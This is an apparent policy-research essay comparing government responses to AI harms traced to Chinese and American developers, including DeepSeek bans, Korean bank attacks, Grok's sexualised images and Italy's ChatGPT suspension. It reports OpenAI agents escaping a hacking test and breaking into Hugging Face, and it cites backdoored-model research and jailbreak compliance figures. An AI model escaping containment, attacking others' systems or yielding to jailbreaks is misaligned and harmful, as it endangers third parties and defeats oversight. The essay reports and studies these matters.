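The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within a week its chatbot was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. On 29 January the security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company. There was no public evidence that anyone had misused the data, so Perset and Aranda would probably call this a hazard rather than an incident.

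Privacy regulators objected separately to DeepSeek storing its users' data in China. Italy's data protection authority asked the company what data it collected and on what legal basis. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The authority had also suspended ChatGPT in 2023, so it was not treating DeepSeek differently because the company was Chinese.

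In February, DeepSeek agreed with South Korea's privacy regulator to pause new downloads in the country and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The regulator found that the company had sent personal data abroad without users' consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to a ByteDance affiliate. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

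Meanwhile, other officials were worrying about what their own staff might type into the chatbot.

| Government | Measure in early 2025 | Whom it affected | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Order to stop processing Italians' data | The public | Compliance with privacy law |
| South Korea, privacy regulator | Pause on new downloads | New users | Compliance; it ended after about ten weeks |
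| South Korea, three ministries | Block on government computers | Officials | A new view of the security risk |
| Taiwan | Ban in public bodies | Officials and state schools, among others | The same |
| Australia | Ban on government devices | Officials | The same |
| Texas, New York and Virginia | Bans on state devices | State employees | The same |

A company can satisfy a privacy regulator by changing how it handles data. It has much less chance of getting a device ban lifted, because the main fear behind these bans was that DeepSeek could be forced to hand data over under Chinese law, which the company can't change. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said his government had acted because of the risk, not the app's country of origin, but the two are hard to separate when the risk comes from that country's laws.

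Virginia also gave reasons unrelated to China. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, the order cited studies that found unencrypted data transmission, a failure to block harmful prompts, and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Researchers have jailbroken American models too, but the order covered only DeepSeek. In Stone's terms, the state had evidence of carelessness and responded with exclusion. Her account would lead us to expect that response only if fear of Chinese access was the main reason for the ban.

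US state measures against DeepSeek in early 2025 give little support to the claim that blame makes restrictions on a foreign developer more likely. Texas restricted DeepSeek along with five other Chinese-linked apps that nobody had blamed for an AI incident, including the social network RedNote and the share-trading app Webull. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills covering DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models. DeepSeek's sudden popularity and its nationality explain these measures better than its exposed database does, though the database probably strengthened the case for them.

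### Naming a developer after the bank attacks

The Korean attacks came to light on 30 September 2026. Two weeks later, the count had reached 16 financial firms and about 100,000 personal records, including names, contact details and resident registration numbers (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Regulators had found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked.

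The tools that CrowdStrike had identified came from five makers: DeepSeek, the Chinese developer Zhipu, Grok's developer xAI, Anthropic and the creators of ARTEX.

One ordinary test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without a given contribution. Here no single developer's contribution clearly meets it, because an attacker with three models could probably have managed if any one of them had been unavailable. The attacker relied mostly on DeepSeek's model, which makes DeepSeek the natural company to name, but heavy use doesn't establish fault. It would help to know where the model was running. If the attacker paid for DeepSeek's online service, DeepSeek might have noticed the misuse and closed the account. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek had no account to close, and the only decision to criticise would be releasing the model with the safeguards it had.

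The evidence about the attacker was no firmer. In one session the attacker asked for help with a résumé for someone described as being in Guangdong, but Lee reports that the attacker first entered a birth date that would have made the person 19 and later gave the age as 26. Police said most of the internet addresses they had found were used to hide the attacker's tracks. Smalley reports that the addresses were linked to at least 12 countries, including Japan, the United States and Vietnam. At the end of October, Lim Jong-in, who chairs Soongsil University's AI committee, was still warning against drawing conclusions about who was responsible (Lee (2026), in *Fines won't fix problem*).

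### Seoul turned to the banks

South Korean President Lee Jae Myung ordered a thorough investigation into data breaches at the country's banks on 4 October and told officials to devise countermeasures. *Lee orders thorough probe into data breaches at local banks* (Lee, 2026) reports that investigators had by then found traces of a Chinese-language tool on a server believed to be the attacker's. Regulators nevertheless focused on the financial industry at an emergency meeting the same day, telling chief executives from banks, insurers, card companies and others to protect customers, compensate any losses and speed up their use of AI in defence.

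The Financial Services Commission, the main financial regulator, then reported that it had found security deficiencies at 130 of 555 firms, or 23.4%. Some had not installed security updates, and some had nobody monitoring their systems at night. The commission's secretary general, Shin Jin-chang, called it "deeply troubling" that firms still failed basic requirements after repeated warnings, including those that followed a huge breach at Lotte Card in 2025. The commission plans to make chief executives and boards more accountable.

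On 19 October the heads of the five largest commercial banks answered questions in the National Assembly, the first time in four years that all five had appeared at the same audit. Two of the banks had reported no related breach. Lee (2026), in *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*, describes apologies and promises to spend more on security. Hana Bank's chief executive also promised full compensation for any losses, although the bank had not confirmed any. The banks had commercial reasons to sound contrite, because their demand deposits had fallen from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion in 11 days (Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). Some of that 3% drop may have been ordinary movement after the end of a quarter.

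The chairman of the Financial Services Commission told parliament that the government's own response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas", which fits poorly with Weaver's theory of blame avoidance. He may have had little choice, because his staff were about to publish evidence that nearly a quarter of the firms they had reviewed were deficient.

The largest rule change was a plan to relax a security requirement in South Korea. Since 2013 the country has made financial firms keep their internal networks separate from the internet, which also keeps out many AI security tools. *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026) reports that on 5 November the authorities said they would replace this requirement in phases with a framework based on AI defences, and gave a task force until the end of March 2027 to draft the plan. Some experts fear that loosening the rules before the replacement safeguards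 are ready will create new weaknesses. The plan grew out of discussions that began before the attacks, so the attacks probably did no more than speed it up.

The separation rule followed a cyberattack in March 2013 that disrupted South Korean banks and broadcasters. The government publicly blamed North Korea and responded by imposing a duty on every domestic financial firm. Banning North Korean products was not an option because South Korean banks weren't buying any.

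Officials in 2026 could have banned foreign products, and several things may explain why they didn't. The regulators in charge supervise banks and have no power over DeepSeek. The attacker had also used American products, which made a ban on Chinese ones look arbitrary. And a ban on using DeepSeek in South Korea would not have protected the banks, because an attacker can use a model against a bank that doesn't run it. Any country that restricts a model after an attack faces this last problem. Removing a bugged camera from an office ends the spying, but a criminal who has a copy of an AI model can keep using it after the office removes its own.

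Korean companies were also coming to depend on Chinese models. On 3 October, in the middle of the attacks, *한국 기업 파고드는 중국산 AI…'모델 종속' 경고등* (김, 2026), on the technology site ZDNet Korea, reported growing use of Alibaba's Qwen and similar open-weight models, and worries about the cost of switching if their licences changed. The site also checked models from Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax and found that by December some of their licences did not list South Korea among the places where people may use the models (김 (2026), in *중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*). Tencent had already excluded South Korea, Britain and the European Union from some licences in 2025, so the bank attacks are unlikely to be the original reason for the exclusions. A more likely reason is that these places have laws that a foreign developer might prefer to avoid.

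South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law that covers domestic and foreign developers, took effect in January 2026. The bank attacks therefore provide little evidence on whether restrictions based on a developer's origin displace general laws, because South Korea already had a general law and imposed no new origin-based restriction. The developers, both Chinese and American, received less attention than the banks.

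### An American order signed before the attacks

On 19 October, the day the bank chiefs testified in Seoul, the US Department of Homeland Security made public an order removing DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. The order dates from July (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). The signed version is dated 24 July, more than nine weeks before the Korean breaches came to light, so the attacks could at most have influenced when the department published it.

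The order uses the 2018 law on supply chain security. Under that law, a council of federal agencies takes referrals about risky suppliers, including from outside the government, and recommends exclusions, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). This order covers only civilian agencies. A law passed in December 2025 had already addressed the use of DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, and AGORA's *Prohibition on Use of DeepSeek on Intelligence Community Systems* reproduces a similar provision that also covers contractors.

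Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, and do the same with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies had 60 days from the order to request an exception. If that period began in July, it ended about four weeks before the public learned of the order.

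Most of the stated reasons concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives intelligence agencies broad access to private companies' infrastructure, and officials might enter sensitive information. The department added that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. None of the reasons concerns criminals using the model against someone else, which is what happened in South Korea.

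DeepSeek did not immediately comment. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security (Chan, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, 2026). That complaint is fairer about some other American measures than about this one, which applies to the government's own computers. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

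Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the order as a "commonsense AI guardrail" in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). "Guardrail" usually means a safeguard on how a model behaves, but Moolenaar used it for a rule about who made the model. If voters understand the word the same way, an exclusion could satisfy some of the demand for safety rules, which is the second effect in the survey experiment proposed earlier, though one word in a press release is weak evidence for this. Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would extend the exclusion to all AI models from foreign adversaries, including models that nobody has blamed for harm.

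The order also came in July 2026, when officials in Washington were considering wider curbs on Chinese AI after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Three days before the date on the DeepSeek order, 장 (2026) described the US and Chinese governments as closing their doors, in the ZDNet Korea article *딥시크·키미 뜨자 美·中 동시에 빗장…AI 패권 전쟁 확전*. Each was trying to control the users, technology and companies in its own AI industry and hold back the other's. In October, Beijing proposed export restrictions on certain advanced models.

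A good, cheap product set off the July debate. That fits the interest-group and race explanations well, because a model that takes customers from American developers threatens them even if it harms no one. It also makes the restriction claim harder to test. When officials are already considering curbs for commercial and strategic reasons, an incident a few months later will look like the cause of whatever they adopt next.

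### The House report

This happened to some extent on November 20th, when Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had begun investigating in April, five months before the Korean attacks, and had asked Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of the models. Their foreword nevertheless presents South Korea as "an early warning".

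The attack on the banks is an awkward example for the report's case. The report warns American companies against adopting Chinese models, but that is not how the banks were harmed, and the attack also involved American products. The example better supports the report's narrower point that Chinese developers are giving away powerful hacking abilities.

The chairmen also cite Huawei as a precedent, whose cheap equipment spread through rural networks before Congress paid to remove it. "The United States has seen this movie before," they write. The comparison supports acting early, since keeping a product out costs less than removing it later. It is weaker evidence that the models pose a similar danger. Telecom equipment needs the supplier's updates for years, which gives the supplier a way in, but a company can run a downloaded model on its own computers with no connection to the developer.

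The report sorts its recommendations under five headings:

- building an American alternative
- knowing which models are running
- sharing threat information and strengthening defences
- imposing costs on "illicit extraction", or training Chinese models on the outputs of American ones
- setting durable rules and working with allies

The Record reported that the chairmen want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This would restrict American companies as users of models rather than as developers. A requirement to know which models are in use would probably affect some American developers too, since a firm that builds on a Chinese model would have to disclose it. None of the headings proposes a safety standard for American models. The group of recommendations on defences, which takes up about five of the twelve pages, comes closest to helping against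 attackers regardless of where their models were made.

The first heading is also in tension with one of the report's own warnings. The chairmen object that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing, because its weights are public. But they also want a competitive American open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone could strip too. They could reply that attackers already have Zhipu's model, so an American equivalent would add little danger while reducing dependence on China. That seems right unless the American model is clearly more capable than Zhipu's.

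The omission of domestic safety standards is not good evidence of displacement, because the investigation was about Chinese models from the start. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), it covered the models' origin, data and training, how companies acquire them, and whether American firms had an affordable alternative. Nobody would expect an inquiry with that scope to produce a safety law for OpenAI. Better evidence would be a legislator who had supported a general bill and then switched to the committees' proposals.

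### Tracing an open-weight model

Restricting Chinese models requires finding them, which the chairmen accept will be difficult. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies then use in their own products.

It can be unclear which country a model comes from. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original censored, though DeepSeek had done most of the training. A month earlier, DeepSeek had released versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on R1's answers. If a developer is defined as the organisation that trained and released a model, each of these models has two developers, one American and one Chinese.

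The Homeland Security order's phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" probably covers R1 1776. It is less clear whether it covers a product that an American company built on the DeepSeek version of Llama, and a contractor several steps down the supply chain may not know to check. Asking the model where it came from doesn't help much, because the answer can be wrong. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, perhaps because its training data contained ChatGPT's answers.

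Investigators can identify the model underneath a product more reliably when they can examine its weights, because a lightly adapted model stays numerically close to its original. Without the weights, they have to rely on the supplier's word or on hints such as how the model splits up words. So a government that wants to know where Chinese models are running needs American companies to disclose which models they have built on. The simplest rule would require every company to disclose the model underneath its product, whatever its origin, and would also help after incidents with American models. A serious attempt to enforce an origin-based restriction could therefore produce a modest, general disclosure rule.

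### Which dangers depend on the developer's country?

The case for treating Chinese models differently is strongest when the user sends data to China. A government can require companies under its jurisdiction to hand over what users type, and an American agency has good reason to keep its data away from the Chinese government. This argument applies to DeepSeek's app and online service, but mostly doesn't apply when an American company runs the weights on American servers. The Homeland Security order doesn't distinguish between the two cases. The argument also applies to other pairs of countries. For South Koreans, an American chatbot is a foreign service under foreign law, although they may reasonably worry less about an ally.

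Hidden behaviour is a danger even when a foreign model runs on domestic computers. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that they could train a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Any developer could train a model this way, but a rival state has more reason to ask for it. This is a reasonable argument for keeping Chinese models out of power stations and defence suppliers, even without evidence of sabotage.

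In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 produced seriously flawed code 19% of the time in ordinary requests and 27% of the time when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike doubted that DeepSeek had intended this, and suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line had accidentally affected its coding. If so, China's political requirements caused the defect without anyone intending it. A buyer would want to know about the defect whether or not it was deliberate.

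Weak safeguards are a different matter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025:

| Test | DeepSeek R1-0528 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% |
| Followed malicious instructions planted to divert an AI agent from its task | 12 times as often, on average | Baseline |

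These differences are large, but the centre is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so it would help if testers elsewhere repeated the tests. DeepSeek has also released several models since then. But if the results are roughly right, they support a general rule at least as much as a ban. A standard requiring models to refuse most malicious requests under a common jailbreak would have excluded R1-0528 without mentioning China, and most of the American models would apparently have met it.

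The difference shrinks once someone tries to remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, an American open-weight model, for less than $200. The danger then depends on how capable the model is. The chairmen report that NIST has judged Zhipu's latest model the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyber tasks. That finding would be equally serious if the developer were in the United States.

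| Danger | Does it depend on the developer's country? | Does running the model at home remove it? | What would reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State access to users' data | Yes | Mostly | Limits on the foreign online service, or general rules on data transfers |
| Hidden behaviour | Partly, through motive | No | Exclusion from sensitive systems, and testing |
| Weak safeguards at release | No | No | A safety standard for every model |
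| Removable safeguards | No | No | Tests before any developer publishes weights, and better defences |

The best argument against a general rule is in the last row. The United States can stop an American developer from publishing dangerous weights, but it has little power over a developer in Beijing, and a criminal can download the Chinese model from a server anywhere. As long as Chinese developers publish models of similar ability, a domestic rule on open weights would burden American developers and do little to keep such models from attackers. This form of the race argument is stronger than the usual one because it concerns whether the rule would work rather than who would get ahead.

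The argument doesn't apply to every rule. American open-weight models may be better than Chinese ones at some dangerous tasks, and testing would show where. OpenAI ran such a test in 2025, before it released gpt-oss. It retrained the model for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous the model could become, and concluded that the retrained version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. A government could require this test of every developer under its jurisdiction, and block a release only when the model would give attackers something they can't already get. The argument also doesn't apply to models that run only on their developers' servers, because the safeguards stay in place and the developer can cut off a user.

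## How have governments responded to harms traced to American AI developers?

American AI developers are foreign companies everywhere except the United States. If blaming a foreign developer leads to bans and blaming a domestic one leads to safety rules, American developers should face bans abroad and new safety rules at home.

### Lawsuits after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how the agents coordinated the attack for days on an unauthorised message board.

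OpenAI announced the incident itself on 21 July, so nobody had to argue about which developer was responsible. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states wrote to the company demanding an explanation. The coalition had 15 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and said that OpenAI's failure to make its products safe put their states at imminent risk. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. By then, OpenAI had promised to slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

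California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the company's practices are a public nuisance, and wants a judge to order it to change them and give up any profits they generated (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In Stone's terms this is mainly a claim of carelessness, and Bonta asked for better practices rather than exclusion, as she would expect. Carelessness also fits what is known of the attack. KQED reported that OpenAI had told its models to hack but not to leave the test or break into another company's servers.

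OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified. The objection has some merit, because a court order would bind only OpenAI. The suit therefore enforces existing law rather than setting a general safety rule, although other developers might change their practices to avoid being sued.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit cites company leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI, so it doesn't rest on the break-in alone.

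States were already suing OpenAI before July. Florida sued the company on 1 June over harm to users, the first state to do so, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The break-in probably added to states' existing willingness to sue.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress was working on a general AI bill before the break-in too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in early June. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, moved her to support the draft.

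On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of the draft covering the most advanced models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the draft became a bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. The break-in may have hurried the sponsors, but they can't have written the bill in response to it. A separate House bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, is more closely connected to the break-in, since its sponsors unveiled it afterwards (Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026)).

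Progress then slowed. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and a provision to override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

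*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Who would test the models | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Revised version released; not passed |
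| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations | Introduced on 3 December; not passed |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Binding safety standards, liability, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

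Some sponsors had the break-in in mind. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs complaining that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" alongside experts' warnings. Maloy, the Republican, mentioned no incident and said companies should show they had done their homework. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) about developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", although he was also responding to warnings from industry executives that week.

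The proposals also got stronger after July. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act kept a similar provision, but none of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. This is roughly what Birkland's account of focusing events predicts when a bill already exists and an incident gives its supporters a better argument. The break-in was not the only cause, however, because Mythos and the industry's own calls for regulation pushed in the same direction.

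None of this is a general safety rule yet. The developer was American and had admitted responsibility, but more than four months later Congress had still not passed such a rule. This matters for the displacement claim because if Congress also fails to pass one after an incident with a Chinese model, the developer's nationality may not be the reason. However, four months is a short time to pass a law, and the toy law took a year.

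The executive branch may act before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as a way to formalise the administration's current approach. If companies already need informal approval before a release, American developers face stricter rules than those in statute, but a later administration could drop the informal requirement without a vote.

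### OpenAI stayed in government use

No federal agency is known to have tried to exclude OpenAI from government use after the break-in, though two other developers were excluded that year. The order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies is dated 24 July, three days after OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked another company. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over contract terms, without any incident, and had signed a deal with OpenAI (AIChief's *Senate Democrats push to enshrine Anthropic's AI guardrails*).

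The dates make the comparison with DeepSeek look more damning than it is. The DeepSeek order mostly concerned Chinese access to officials' data, while OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test inside the company, not from a government office. Agencies might reasonably have concluded that their staff's use of ChatGPT was no riskier than before. Still, an agency worried about a supplier losing control of its systems had the legal power to ask questions, and the government showed in the Anthropic case that it would use such powers on an American company when it wanted to.

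Officials sometimes restrict domestic products for security reasons too. In March 2024 the House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because it could leak data to cloud services the House had not approved. The ban was not generally seen as a judgement about Microsoft's loyalties, and the company was already planning a version for government customers.

Concern about foreign rivals did not stop lawmakers from proposing general bills either. On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bipartisan bill to help AI companies share information about foreign adversaries copying their models. Four months later, Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. One senator is limited evidence, but he evidently did not think the information-sharing bill was enough.

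### The Grok images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. Grok often complied and publicly posted pictures of them in bikinis or less. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Grok's developer, xAI, also owned X at the time, so the same company built the model, deployed it and published the results. This made it harder to blame anyone other than xAI and the users who had typed the requests.

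| Government | Response in early 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January; lifted the block conditionally on 1 February | Enforcement of existing law |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January; lifted the block on 23 January | Enforcement of existing law |
| United Kingdom, regulator | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January | Enforcement of existing law |
| United Kingdom, government | Brought a new criminal offence into force on 6 February | General rule |
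| European Union | Opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January | Enforcement of existing law |
| California | Opened an investigation on 14 January and ordered xAI to stop two days later | Enforcement of existing law |

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's regulator blocked Grok after sending X and xAI two notices. It thought their replies relied too much on users reporting abuse. The Philippines also blocked Grok, for less than a week.

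The officials who imposed these blocks objected to what Grok was producing, under laws on obscene content that also bind domestic companies, and they said what would end the blocks. Malaysia and Indonesia both restored access after X described new safeguards, and Indonesia warned that it would block Grok again if the problem returned. Because each block stopped a single foreign product, a count of bans that ignored the reasons for them would group these blocks with origin-based restrictions such as India's ban on TikTok, which is still in force.

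Ofcom, the online safety regulator, investigated whether X had protected people in Britain from illegal content. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to have the site blocked. The government also brought into force an offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent, or asking someone else to. The offence applies to everyone, but Parliament had passed it in 2025, and ministers had announced a ban on "nudification" tools that December, before most people had heard of the problem with Grok. The scandal seems to have sped up rules that were already planned.

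The European Commission is using the Digital Services Act, which it also applies to TikTok and Facebook, to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before putting them on the platform. During negotiations over the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed adding a ban on AI systems that make such images. Europe therefore considered a new rule for every developer even though a foreign one was blamed, and that blame may have helped.

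xAI is a Californian company, so California was dealing with a domestic developer, and its response resembled the European ones. The attorney general told xAI to stop creating and distributing the images, citing state laws that apply to any company. At the federal level, the Senate passed a bill on 13 January to let victims sue people who make such images, much like one it had passed in 2024. The administration went the other way on purchasing. On 12 January, while Indonesia and Malaysia were blocking Grok, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring it onto its networks.

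X changed Grok within days. On 9 January it limited image generation on the platform to paying users. A spokesman for the British prime minister said this merely turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X said Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. So many governments were acting at once that it is hard to know which of them prompted the changes.

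### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority was the first Western regulator to block a major chatbot, the American-made ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed the payment details of about 1.2% of subscribers. Ten days later the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

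The authority's complaints went well beyond the bug. It said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no valid legal basis for training on so much of it, and did nothing to keep out children under 13. In April it published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month:

- publish a clear notice explaining how ChatGPT uses personal data, including the data of people who have never used it
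- base the training on consent or on "legitimate interest", rather than on a contract with users
- give people a way to object to the use of their data, and to have false statements about them corrected or erased
- ask users to confirm their age, and submit a plan for a stronger age check

ChatGPT became available again on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline. The authority continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI appealed the fine.

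The same authority sent DeepSeek questions before ordering anything, so it was quicker to block OpenAI, the American company. OpenAI's executives met the authority by video within a week of the order and agreed to make changes, while DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it. Neither company had an office in the EU at the time, but OpenAI had appointed a representative there.

Italy's competition authority also opened a case against DeepSeek, in 2025, because the company did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot's answers could be false. The authority later closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings. This suggests that DeepSeek's trouble with the privacy regulator had more to do with how the company responded to that regulator than with its nationality.

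Italy's block did not take the place of wider rules either. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models to its version of the AI Act. The most serious resistance came that November from France, Germany and Italy itself, whose governments wanted to replace binding rules for such models with codes of conduct. France and Germany had promising developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Some governments became less keen on a general rule when it threatened to burden domestic companies as well as American ones, as the interest-group explanation predicts.

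### Why some blocks end and others don't

| Case | Developer's country | Main objection | Developer's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and TikTok, 2018 | China | Pornography and other content | Promised moderators and a local office | Block lifted after about a week |
| India and TikTok, 2020 | China | Threat to sovereignty and security | Denied sharing data with China | Permanent ban |
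| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | United States | Privacy | Met the conditions | Suspension lifted after four weeks |
| Italy and DeepSeek, 2025 | China | Privacy | Said European law did not apply | Order with no end date |
| South Korea and DeepSeek downloads, 2025 | China | Privacy | Changed its privacy policy | Pause lifted after about ten weeks |
| Indonesia and Grok, 2026 | United States | Sexual images | Described new safeguards | Block lifted after about three weeks |

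Every developer in the table was foreign to the government that acted, so being foreign can't explain why some blocks were shorter than others. Being Chinese isn't enough to explain the difference either, since Indonesia's block on TikTok was shorter than its later block on Grok, and South Korea allowed DeepSeek downloads to resume.

The developer's cooperation fits these cases better. In all four cases where access returned, the developer had agreed to change something. But cooperation only helps when the developer can fix what the government objects to. A company can add an age check or stop its model from undressing people in images, but TikTok could not resolve a border dispute. Because the kind of harm limits what cooperation can achieve, the two explanations are hard to separate with only six cases.

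Whether a developer has a local office seems to affect how a government responds. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February 2026 as part of an investigation that included the Grok images. A government with no offices to search and no large fine to threaten has fewer options, such as blocking the service. This could explain why Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok while Britain and the EU opened proceedings, but Indonesia and Malaysia also have stricter laws on sexual content and a longer history of blocking websites. A local office may also be as much a result of cooperation as a cause of it, since opening one is sometimes part of a settlement, as it was for TikTok in Indonesia.

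Fear of American retaliation may lead some governments to treat American companies leniently, but it does not appear to be decisive. In January 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna threatened legislation to sanction Britain if it blocked X. Yet Indonesia and Malaysia, which are less able than Britain to resist American pressure, were the first to act.

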